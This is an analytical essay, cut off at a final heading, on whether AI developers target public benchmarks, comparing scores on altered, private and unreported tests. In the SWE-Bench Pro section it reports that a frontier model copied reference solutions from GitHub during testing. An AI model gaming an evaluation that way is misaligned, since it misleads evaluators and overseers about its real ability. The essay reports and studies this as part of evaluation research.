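Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench through Unlap on 20 October 2026. They took 89 of the DeepSWE tasks, changed the requirements or the starting code, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. One change requires lowercase filenames. Qin and colleagues report in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that many agents' scores fell sharply. They repeated the comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, running both versions of the tasks in the same harness.

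| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop (points) | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 18% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 19% |

Each model had four attempts at every original task and two at every altered one. With 89 tasks, the standard error of each drop is at most about 7 points, and probably well below that because the two versions of each task are so similar. The drops are therefore probably real, but the 2.5-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

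### Familiar tasks or harder ones

Qin and colleagues take the drops as a sign that the models may have overfitted to DeepSWE. Extra difficulty would explain them about as well. If each change added a requirement that any competent agent missed in 18% of otherwise successful attempts, a model that solves 75.8% of the original tasks would solve 62.2% of the altered ones, and one that solves 83.8% would solve 68.7%. Both figures are within a point of the measured scores. This doesn't rule out overfitting, because two models that had overfitted equally would also show similar drops.

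The requirement to use lowercase filenames is easy to meet, so failing it is weak evidence of poor programming skill. An agent might break the rule because it practised on the original task and reproduces what it learned there, or because it loses track of a small instruction during a long job. If many failed submissions contained odd details from the original reference solution, memory would be the likely cause.

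A control model would help more. GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE when the benchmark came out, according to Mentat, and is very unlikely to have trained on the tasks because they had not been published before then. If GPT-5.5 also lost 18% of its score on the altered tasks, difficulty alone would account for the drops. If it lost only 5%, most of the drop in the newer models would presumably come from familiarity with the original tasks. The replication includes only models that came out after DeepSWE, so it cannot settle this. Harder tasks should affect equally strong agents about equally, so if some agents in Lo and Lo's larger group dropped much less than others of similar strength, that would suggest difficulty was not the only cause.

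Leaked test items are another possible cause in Kimi K3.1 Pro's case. DeepSWE's tasks had been public for months when the model was released, and Qin and colleagues found signs that it contained information about hidden tests from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench.

The drop in scores on altered tasks can also understate the effect of targeting. An altered task keeps the same project, much the same feature and the same style of checker, so training on DeepSWE-like tasks would raise scores on both versions, just as training on half of MuSR raised scores on the other half. A test like MaxxBench is therefore good at detecting overfitting to particular tasks but can hardly detect training on similar ones.

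### The drop beside the rise

In May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 24% on DeepSWE and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 8%. By the autumn, newer models from Moonshot and DeepSeek solved 84% and 76% of the 89 tasks in the replication. How much of this rise remains when the tasks are altered?

The comparison is rough because the older and newer models differ in more than their post-training, and the scores come from different harnesses and sets of tasks. Datacurve also revised the benchmark in June to grade the agents' code in a clean environment, although *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those in the first version.

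Still, none of these differences is likely to explain a 60-point rise. K2.6's score of 24% is about 27 of the 113 tasks. Even if all 27 were among the 89 that Lo and Lo used, K2.6 would have scored only about 30% on those. The largest harness effect that Epoch AI found on SWE-bench Verified was 15 points.

The older models' scores on the altered tasks are missing, so the table gives two estimates of the remaining rise. One assumes the older model would have lost nothing on the altered tasks, and the other assumes it would have lost the same share of its score as its successor did.

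| | Kimi K2.6 to K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Rise on the original tasks | 59.8 points | 67.8 points |
| Rise on altered tasks if the older model loses nothing | 44.0 points | 54.5 points |
| Rise on altered tasks if it loses the same share | 48.5 points | 55.9 points |
| Part of the rise that survives | 74–81% | 80–82% |

The newer models solve most tasks with changed requirements, whereas the older models could not solve most of the tasks even in their original form. Qin and colleagues suggest that scores on familiar tasks may be rising without corresponding gains in generalisation, but that seems too strong for tasks this close to the originals. On these rough figures, about a fifth or a quarter of the rise comes from some mixture of overfitting and extra difficulty. The rest comes from general improvement and practice on similar work, and MaxxBench cannot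 measure how much each contributed.

Developers pay attention to DeepSWE. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) plots DeepSWE scores for successive versions of a model during reinforcement learning, each at several levels of reasoning effort, to show that the model came to need fewer tokens. The chart is legitimate and informative, but a developer who has these scores can also keep whichever version or training recipe scores best. This can favour models that suit the benchmark even if no similar tasks are added to their training.

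The best American models rose much less over the same period. GPT-5.5 scored 70% at the start, and GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% in the September launch figures that Marie compared. The Chinese models may simply have caught up, or their developers may have worked specifically on this kind of task. In the second case, the models should do noticeably worse on tests their developers had less chance to prepare for.

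### Public and private code in SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, made SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified and designed it to allow comparison of models' results on public and private tasks. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public part and a held-out part, both drawn from open-source projects, and a private part drawn from the closed code of partner start-ups. The public part has 731 tasks, and *TestJack* points out that it is the only part with published reference solutions.

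A gap between public and private scores at launch would be weak evidence of benchmark-targeted training, because start-up code may just be harder to work on. The evidence would be much stronger if the gap widened with each generation of models, because the tasks would stay the same and developers can model their training tasks closely only on the public ones.

Scale also relies on copyleft licences such as the GPL to protect the open-source parts. These licences require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms, so Scale considers it unlikely that commercial developers trained on the projects. This protection is weak because anyone can still download the code from GitHub.

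*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub during testing on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up 16% of the benchmark. The paper also cites SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. If that comparison covered all 731 tasks, the model's score fell by 23 percentage points. Looking up answers during a test is separate from targeting a benchmark in training, but a reader who sees only the final scores can't tell the two apart.

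The team, from Scale and the model developer Reflection AI, also repaired or removed 480 faulty tasks. In 141 tasks, the hidden tests checked for something missing from the instructions. In another 22, the instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests. The revised public set has 642 tasks. Agents can no longer reach the internet during a test, and the grader applies their changes to a fresh copy of the project.

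The top scores stayed high on the revised tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of them, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. When Scale first described the benchmark, the best models solved only around 23% of the public tasks. Repairs to the tasks explain only a little of this rise. Dan and colleagues mention OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the original tasks were broken. If no model could solve any of those honestly, a score of 23% on all tasks corresponds to 33% on the sound ones. General progress and practice on similar tasks probably both contributed to the rest of the rise, from 33% to over 90%. Blocking the internet prevents models from looking up fixes, but some may remember them from these projects.

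Some models do far worse on the team's Hard split, a subset of 51 difficult tasks. Judging by the numbers of failures, something other than overfitting seems to explain the drop.

| Model | Score on all 642 tasks | Tasks failed | Score on the 51 hard tasks | Hard tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 4 | 98.0% | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 16 | 88.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 33 | 58.8% | 21 |
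| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 44 | 88.2% | 6 |

Gemini failed fewer tasks than Sonnet overall, but in the Hard split it failed more than three times as many. The *Beam Model Technical Report* defines the split as tasks that at least two of five reference model families had failed. If Gemini was one of the five, the tasks were selected partly based on its own failures, so its score was bound to fall, as happens when benchmark builders keep only the draft questions that a current model gets wrong.

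The revision covers only the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, so results on private code have to come from another benchmark. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed production code from businesses and gave agents tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and migrating customers. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%. It scored 99.1% on the revised SWE-Bench Pro and 67.4% on DeepSWE in the launch figures.

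Targeting would produce this order of scores, with the lowest on code that developers could not have seen. The order would be the same if Real-SWE were the hardest of the three tests. Company code has local rules that an agent has to work out, and benchmark builders have good reason to pick tasks that current models fail. Real-SWE also has only ten tasks, so even with eight attempts at each, the standard error of the top score could be as high as 15 points. The rankings are a little more informative than the scores. GPT-6 Astra came second on Real-SWE, so the leaders on private code were already familiar from the public tables.

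### An index with more private tests

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hosting services, rebuilt its main index so that tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the best model led the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 12 points in the new version, compared with 3 points in the old one. (Moonshot had announced K3.1 Pro's weights but not yet released them.) A Chinese news report, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), links the wider gap to the switch from public to private questions and to the greater weight on practical agent tasks.

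A switch to private tests would produce this pattern if open-weight developers had tuned their models for public tests more than their rivals had. But the company also changed the subjects and the weights. Multiplying the score difference between Claude Opus 5.5, the leader, and Kimi K3.1 Pro on each test by that test's weight shows roughly where the 12 points come from. Kimi's FrontierCode score is from 杨's report, and the other scores are from Artificial Analysis.

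| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming, private) | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2 (physics, private subset) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

These four tests account for about 11.5 of the 12 points. Almost 7 of those points come from Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis does not describe as private. The other five tests carry half the weight and together contribute almost nothing, although they include a fully private test of office work. Kimi therefore looks like a model that is good at office work and ordinary command-line tasks but weaker at science, and the difference between public and private tests does not fully explain its results.

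K3.1 Pro's two Terminal-Bench results are more suspicious. *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, on news.at, gives Moonshot's own Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores as 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis measured 67% for K3.1 Pro, the best score of any model in its index. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where agents also work in a command line but on scientific research, K3.1 Pro scored 34% and Astra 63%. The signs that K3.1 Pro had information about hidden tests from Terminal-Bench 4.0 make its first place there hard to trust. But its low score on the science version could also reflect weaker scientific ability, since it was behind on the physics and expert questions too. New command-line tasks without any science would separate these explanations much better.

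### When a private test changes

FrontierCode is a private programming test by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It grades code changes on whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Cognition replaced version 1.1 with a new version in October 2026, and its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
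| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |

These drops differ a lot between models, unlike the two in the MaxxBench replication. Opus 5.5 led SWE-2 by 4.6 points on the old version and by 21.6 points on the new one. A uniform increase in difficulty would be unlikely to push two models with similar scores so far apart.

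Targeting is one possible reason. SWE-2 is presumably Cognition's own model, judging by the names of its earlier ones, and the company that wrote the test would find it easiest to train for that kind of task, even by accident. But the new tasks also have stricter grading criteria, and their reference solutions touch 67% more files and change 89% more lines. Opus 5.5 and Astra may simply be better at large changes, which would hardly have shown on the smaller tasks in version 1.1. In that case the old scores accurately reflected skill at small changes but were a misleading guide to programming in general, roughly as the task-by-task view would predict.

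DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the models that dropped on MaxxBench, did fairly well on FrontierCode 2.0. Artificial Analysis measured its score at 28%, which is 18 points behind Opus 5.5 but slightly above the scores in Cognition's table for the new flagship models from Google and Meta. If DeepSeek's 75.8% on DeepSWE came mostly from narrow preparation, the model should have done worse than this on a private test with much stricter grading.

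### Strong results where nobody could copy

Some results are more direct evidence against the idea that fast-rising models only do well on famous tests. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a private test where models produce spreadsheets, presentations and mock-ups from thousands of input files. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) rates it at 1543, just behind Claude Fable 5 at 1574 and far above Kimi K2.6 at 816. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 727-point lead means winning more than 98% of direct comparisons. K3 also met 51% of the graders' specific criteria, compared with 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

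K3 is a very large model and took nearly an hour per task, so part of this gain required more computing. But it is a real gain on tasks that Moonshot could not have copied. So while this product line's DeepSWE score rose steeply, Moonshot's changes between K2.6 and K3 also improved the model outside public coding benchmarks.

K3.1 Pro also did well on Android Bench, Google's test of building and converting Android apps. Its pass rate was 24.0%, above GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Google's own Gemini 4 Argon, according to *谷歌更新安卓 AI 开发基准榜单*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The exact order means little, because the standard error is as much as 8 points with only 30 tasks, and K3.1 Pro ran in Moonshot's own agent software. But if K3.1 Pro were skilled only at a few famous benchmarks, it should have scored well below these rivals.

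Moonshot's internal figures show a more modest gain. K3.1 Pro is the earlier K3 with further post-training, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that stage better than most comparisons of released models do. On Kimi Code Bench, the company's own test of long programming tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%, according to news.at. That gain of about 5 points is useful but small for a model that took first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A developer can also train towards its own test, which it knows much better than anyone else's.

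Private questions prevent a developer from copying test items, but the developer can still train its model on similar tasks. Artificial Analysis publicly describes what AA-Briefcase involves, so a lab that wants a better score can commission thousands of tasks with messy folders and requests for spreadsheets. Anyone who tests a closed model through its developer's service also has to send that developer the questions, and outsiders must trust it not to train on them.

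## Whether benchmarks that developers do not target rise as fast

Another way to look for targeting is to compare score gains on benchmarks developers care about with gains on ones they mostly ignore. If training improves models in general, scores on the ignored benchmarks should rise about as fast. But raw gains aren't comparable, because benchmarks differ in difficulty.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

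Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

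Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so the team estimated them by finding the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, they set both by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

With those values, GPT-4's estimated capability of 1.60 gives a predicted WinoGrande score of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)) = 1 / 1.20, or 83%. The table adds GPT-5 and a hypothetical harder benchmark.

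| Model | Capability | WinoGrande (D = 0, α = 1) | Invented benchmark (D = 2.5, α = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

The same improvement in capability adds 10 points on the easy test and 62 on the hard one, so raw gains are a poor guide to which benchmark is rising faster.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Repeating the estimate 100 times with random sets of benchmarks left out gave a median of 0.54, so the trend doesn't depend on a few unusual tests. But if developers had targeted most of the 38 benchmarks, they would have targeted most of any random selection too.

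### Benchmarks that developers report

Ho and colleagues used the scale both to estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency and to test directly for targeting. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, had publicly reported a score on it. Unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the team kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left nine reported benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath (a set of very hard mathematics problems). They compared these with the ten unreported benchmarks that had the most results.

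Researchers estimated each model's capability separately from reported and unreported benchmarks. To link the two scales, they included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, and they repeated the estimates with different anchors. On average, models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks.

At 0.55 units a year, 0.12 units is about 2.6 months of progress. Uncertainty in the trend alone gives a range of 2.1 to 3.2 months. The paper gives the gap as a sixth of a year, or two months, which would fit the faster rate of 0.69 units a year it reports after April 2024.

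A gap of this size could also arise by chance, because any two groups of benchmarks will differ a little. To test this, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor and measured the gap each time. Depending on the anchor, 10% to 37% of the random splits gave a gap at least as large as the real one, with an average of 22%. They conclude that they have no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report scores selectively.

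### What the comparison could have missed

That conclusion is weaker than it may sound. If the gaps from random splits follow a bell curve, the observed gap had to reach roughly 0.19 to 0.26 units to be significant at the usual 5% level, depending on whether the test counted gaps in both directions. That is 4 to 6 months of progress, and the test would have missed a true gap of that size about half the time.

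The equation creates a more serious problem. Suppose that training on benchmark-like tasks makes every model perform on the reported benchmarks as if its capability were higher by some amount δ. The predicted score is then

σ(α(C + δ − D)) = σ(α(C − (D − δ)))

The right-hand side describes an ordinary model on an easier benchmark. If targeting gave every model a 0.3-unit advantage on SWE-bench Verified, the program would estimate the benchmark to be 0.3 units easier and leave its estimates of the models' capabilities unchanged. The anchor doesn't help, because its scores are the same in both groups. Similarly, an advantage that grew in proportion to capability would change the estimated slope instead of the capability estimates.

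The cancellation isn't quite perfect, because the program also penalises extreme values, but the test can detect little besides uneven targeting, where some models gained much more than others of similar ability. Averaging over all the models probably hides part of that too. The small gap is therefore some evidence that the reported benchmarks don't badly distort the ranking of models, but it is hardly any evidence against an advantage that all the large developers share.

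Testing whether targeting has grown would require comparing older and newer models. A researcher could measure how scores on reported and unreported benchmarks were related among models released before 2025, then use that relationship to predict newer models' scores on the unreported benchmarks from their scores on the reported ones. If newer models kept falling short of the predictions, their scores on the reported benchmarks would have risen faster than their general capability.

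Some benchmarks may also be in the wrong group. Developers may report a score without having trained for the test. Cybench measures hacking skill, and a company may report its score to warn about risk. Some unreported benchmarks also closely resemble reported ones. OSUniverse and OSWorld both test whether a model can operate a computer through its graphical interface, but only OSWorld counts as optimised-for, even though training for it would probably raise scores on both. Such errors make the two groups more alike and so tend to shrink the gap. Selective reporting would widen it, because developers prefer to publish flattering scores.

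Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the research and employs two of the five authors. The other three work at Epoch AI. Google DeepMind's interest in the answer is a good reason to repeat the test, though not to dismiss the result. The code is public, so anyone could repeat it, and more data is now available. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the organisation's capability index, which uses the same method, covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

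### One factor behind most scores

The single scale works fairly well, which is some evidence for the generality view. Among benchmarks with more than 25 results, the equation accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores, although it gives each model only one number.

Principal component analysis can be used to study a similar question without assuming a formula. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains. Epoch AI found in its "Claudiness" essay that the first component accounted for about half of the variation. All of that component's weights are positive and most are similar, so it is close to a plain average of the scores.

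The twelve benchmarks with the largest weights include five that Ho and colleagues class as unreported, such as SimpleBench and WeirdML. Their weights run from 0.22 to 0.27, while those of the other seven run from 0.19 to 0.30, so the five follow the common factor about as closely as the famous benchmarks do. This is probably better evidence for general gains than the 0.12-unit gap, but most of the unreported benchmarks are not among the twelve. Epoch AI also had to fill in many missing scores from those of similar models, which tends to make benchmarks look more alike.

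Other analyses find an even larger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that it explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for recent frontier models. Epoch AI's figure may be lower because its benchmarks are more varied and include games, video and computer use. Even so, Epoch AI finds that benchmarks in different categories correlate only somewhat less than benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, with median rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.79 respectively.

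Some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured this effect using 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in the original scores, and 77% after he subtracted from each score the amount expected from the model's release date. Models that scored well for their release date on one benchmark still usually did so on the others.

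A model's size, as well as its age, could raise all its scores at once. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) predicts that the first component mainly reflects model size. If so, the common factor may largely result from pretraining, which even Sutskever credits with broad gains, and it would provide little evidence about whether reinforcement learning also has broad effects.

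Krakauer found tentative evidence that scores on different benchmarks are less correlated among newer models. On four benchmarks, the first principal component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer accepts that he cannot confirm a change statistically. The 79.4% share for recent frontier models is evidence against a decline, although it comes from different benchmarks.

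### Skills that transfer or training on everything

Even a very large common factor could come either from skills that transfer or from separate training for each skill. Epoch AI's best clue to which explanation is right is the second component, which captures variation that the general component does not.

This component gives large positive weights to The Agent Company (simulated office work), OSUniverse, OSWorld and the Factorio Learning Environment (based on a factory-building game). It gives negative weights to two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on the component are all Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest are all OpenAI's. Ho and colleagues see the same pattern in their data. Claude models score higher than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a multimodal test, while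 Gemini models tend to do the reverse.

Anthropic concentrated on coding and other work with tools, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence that developers train these skills separately. If a single underlying ability governed all performance, a developer could not have produced models with such uneven abilities.

The argument is reasonable, but the negative weights can be misread. The first component's weights are all positive, and the method requires the second component to be independent of the first, so the second must have both positive and negative weights. The negative weight on mathematics means that Claude models are weaker there than their general level suggests, not that they are weak in absolute terms or that coding practice harmed them. The component is also only borderline significant.

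The positive weights could also reflect transfer between similar tasks. Ho and colleagues class The Agent Company, OSUniverse and the Factorio test as unreported, and Claude models do unusually well on all three. If Anthropic didn't train for these tests specifically, its work on tool use carried over to them, even to a factory game that has little in common with resolving a bug report. Since Claude models are weaker at mathematics, that would suggest that skills transfer widely among tasks with a similar structure but much less to other tasks. The training experiments found something similar. But Anthropic's training data is private, so it may have trained the models on office simulations and games as well.

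### Looking for tests nobody has trained for

Epoch AI suggests separating the two explanations by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with questions that cannot have leaked, and checking whether its scores follow the common factor. If skills transfer, the models that lead on other benchmarks should lead on this one too, but if every gain comes from separate training, the ranking of models should look closer to random.

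The essay itself raises two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what it was trained on. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also get the most attention, so a collection of well-known unusual tests would make models look narrower than they are.

Epoch AI has since made several tests that might qualify. One has models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game, repeatedly to see whether they learn from experience. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that models did not improve over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert humans.

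By October, however, GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. It had found one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has now banned. Finding the card takes some skill at the game, but a score that relies on it is poor evidence of learning from experience, which the test is meant to measure. So an unusual test can produce a misleading jump in scores even if no developer has targeted it.

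Epoch AI's results on *Slay the Spire*, a card-based video game, favour broad gains more clearly. A few months earlier, frontier models could barely win, and they now win at least 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Developers have little commercial reason to train for the game, because few customers pay for a model that plays it. But games are convenient training environments because a program can check the result, and a developer that used hundreds of them might well include something similar.

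Epoch AI also plots each model's score on the board game against the score predicted by Epoch's capability index, which is close to the comparison the essay proposed. If models improved only on tasks they had trained on, the index would predict their board game scores poorly. The check is not fully independent, since the board game is one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, but a single benchmark should have little influence on the total. A dozen such tests in different fields, each with results from several generations of models, would be much more convincing than one game.

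### Public and private tests that reach their limits

If targeting depended on access to the questions, private benchmarks should stay useful for longer than public ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML, 2026) tested this idea on 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference. The paper did not measure how fast scores rise, so it does not show that they rise as fast on private benchmarks as on public ones.

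The paper calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. For each benchmark, the team took the gap between the first and fifth best scores, s₁ and s₅, and compared it with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap. If the top five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. If their scores are far apart, the index is close to 0. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The team estimates the standard error at 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92, which they class as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

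Those classes depend heavily on how the team calculated the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the team used the square root of the number of questions as the sample size, so MATH-500 counts as having about 22 questions. With the full 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which the team classes as low. When the team used the full number for every benchmark, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five classes, but their order changed little, so the order is more trustworthy than the count of 29.

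The index measures how tightly the leading models' scores cluster at one moment, not how fast they rose. If the top five models rose from 20% to 80% in a year on one benchmark and from 20% to 30% in three years on another, and finished within a point of each other on both, both benchmarks would get a high index. The team found such clustering well below the ceiling on LiveBench, a regularly updated test where the leaders scored around 79% and the index was 0.99. One would also expect clustering if all developers were improving at a similar pace, whether through targeting or general progress.

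The comparison also covers only four private benchmarks, against 56 public ones. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, there is a 7% chance that none of the four private ones would be, even if secrecy made no difference. So even if all four had been unsaturated, a simple count would not have met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Akhtar and colleagues say their result rejects the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster, but with so few private benchmarks, it only fails to support that idea.

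Developers should have the most reason to target the benchmarks that appear most often in their technical reports. Yet after adjusting for benchmark age, the team found almost no correlation (0.05) between how often a benchmark appeared in those reports and how saturated it was. This could mean that targeting has little effect on how closely the leading models' scores cluster. But the team drew mainly on benchmarks that had appeared in at least five developers' reports, so the sample contains few tests that developers ignored.

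Akhtar and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that keeping a test's questions secret is not enough once people know what kind of questions it contains. As with AA-Briefcase, a developer can work from the published description. For example, Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* has 100 positions that appear in no other source, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised them. But Epoch AI explains that a program generated the positions, that each has a single best move, and that the chess engine Stockfish determines that move. Stockfish is free, so a developer could generate a million positions in the same way, reward a model for picking the engine's move, and raise its score without seeing any of the 100. The model would have become better at chess puzzles, but the gain might add little to the spatial reasoning and planning that Epoch AI hopes to measure.

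## Passing a benchmark's tests and producing acceptable work

The tests in a software benchmark check only part of what a project needs. A code change should also be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave unrelated code alone. The project's maintainers can judge all of this. If they reject many changes that pass the tests, the benchmark score overstates how often a model does acceptable work.

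### Patches that maintainers would not merge

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, made this comparison for SWE-bench Verified in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. METR paid four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-written patches as they normally would. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

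Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Because the correction changes only the acceptance rate, the two gaps imply that, on average, the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

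The 68% is based on 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars leave out. The gap would be about 20 points if the true rate were 61% and about 27 if it were 75%. The gap is therefore real, but its size is less certain than the error bars suggest. METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable. This probably matters little, because METR separately checked 27 tasks and found only one where a valid patch had failed the tests.

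Maintainers rejected many of the patches only for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the bug, even though they passed the tests. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The agents had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to ignore whether patches included tests, which they would normally require.

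METR also converted the test results and the maintainers' decisions into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR considers a large difference well supported, but SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length to estimate either number precisely.

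### METR's smaller comparison from 2025

An earlier test had an even worse result. For its *Research Update* (August 2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects used in its trial of how AI affects developers' speed. The model passed the maintainers' own tests in 38% (±19 points) of attempts. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that a project could merge without changes.

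Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, so the contrast between passing and mergeable rests on a small sample. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a patch mergeable, about a third of the average time for doing the whole task by hand. These patches could therefore still save their users time.

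The later study was more lenient about missing tests and used much smaller changes. The human solutions in its sample averaged about 17 lines, while METR reports an average of over 500 for the earlier study. Comparing the two results is therefore weak evidence of whether models improved in between.

In the 2025 study, poor documentation and formatting were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in patches that failed. The small number of patches makes this weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, passing the tests gives almost no information about the rest of a patch's quality.

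### Turning maintainers' judgement into a grader

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark tries to automate maintainers' judgement of patches. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 projects wrote the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are "blockers", and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Others add to the score but are not essential.

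One task requires the agent to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer warning, then sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the right text, so an ordinary test would pass. The maintainer made this a blocker because if a programmer later changed where LOG_WARNING sends its messages, only the first line of the warning would go to the new destination.

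Opus 4.8 had the best score at launch, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores cannot be compared directly with SWE-bench scores, because the tasks are different and Cognition wanted a hard test. Grading also still depends partly on an AI model's interpretation of the criteria. Even so, Cognition's benchmark shows that a test can cover much more of a maintainer's judgement than older benchmarks did.

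### Research that the original authors rejected

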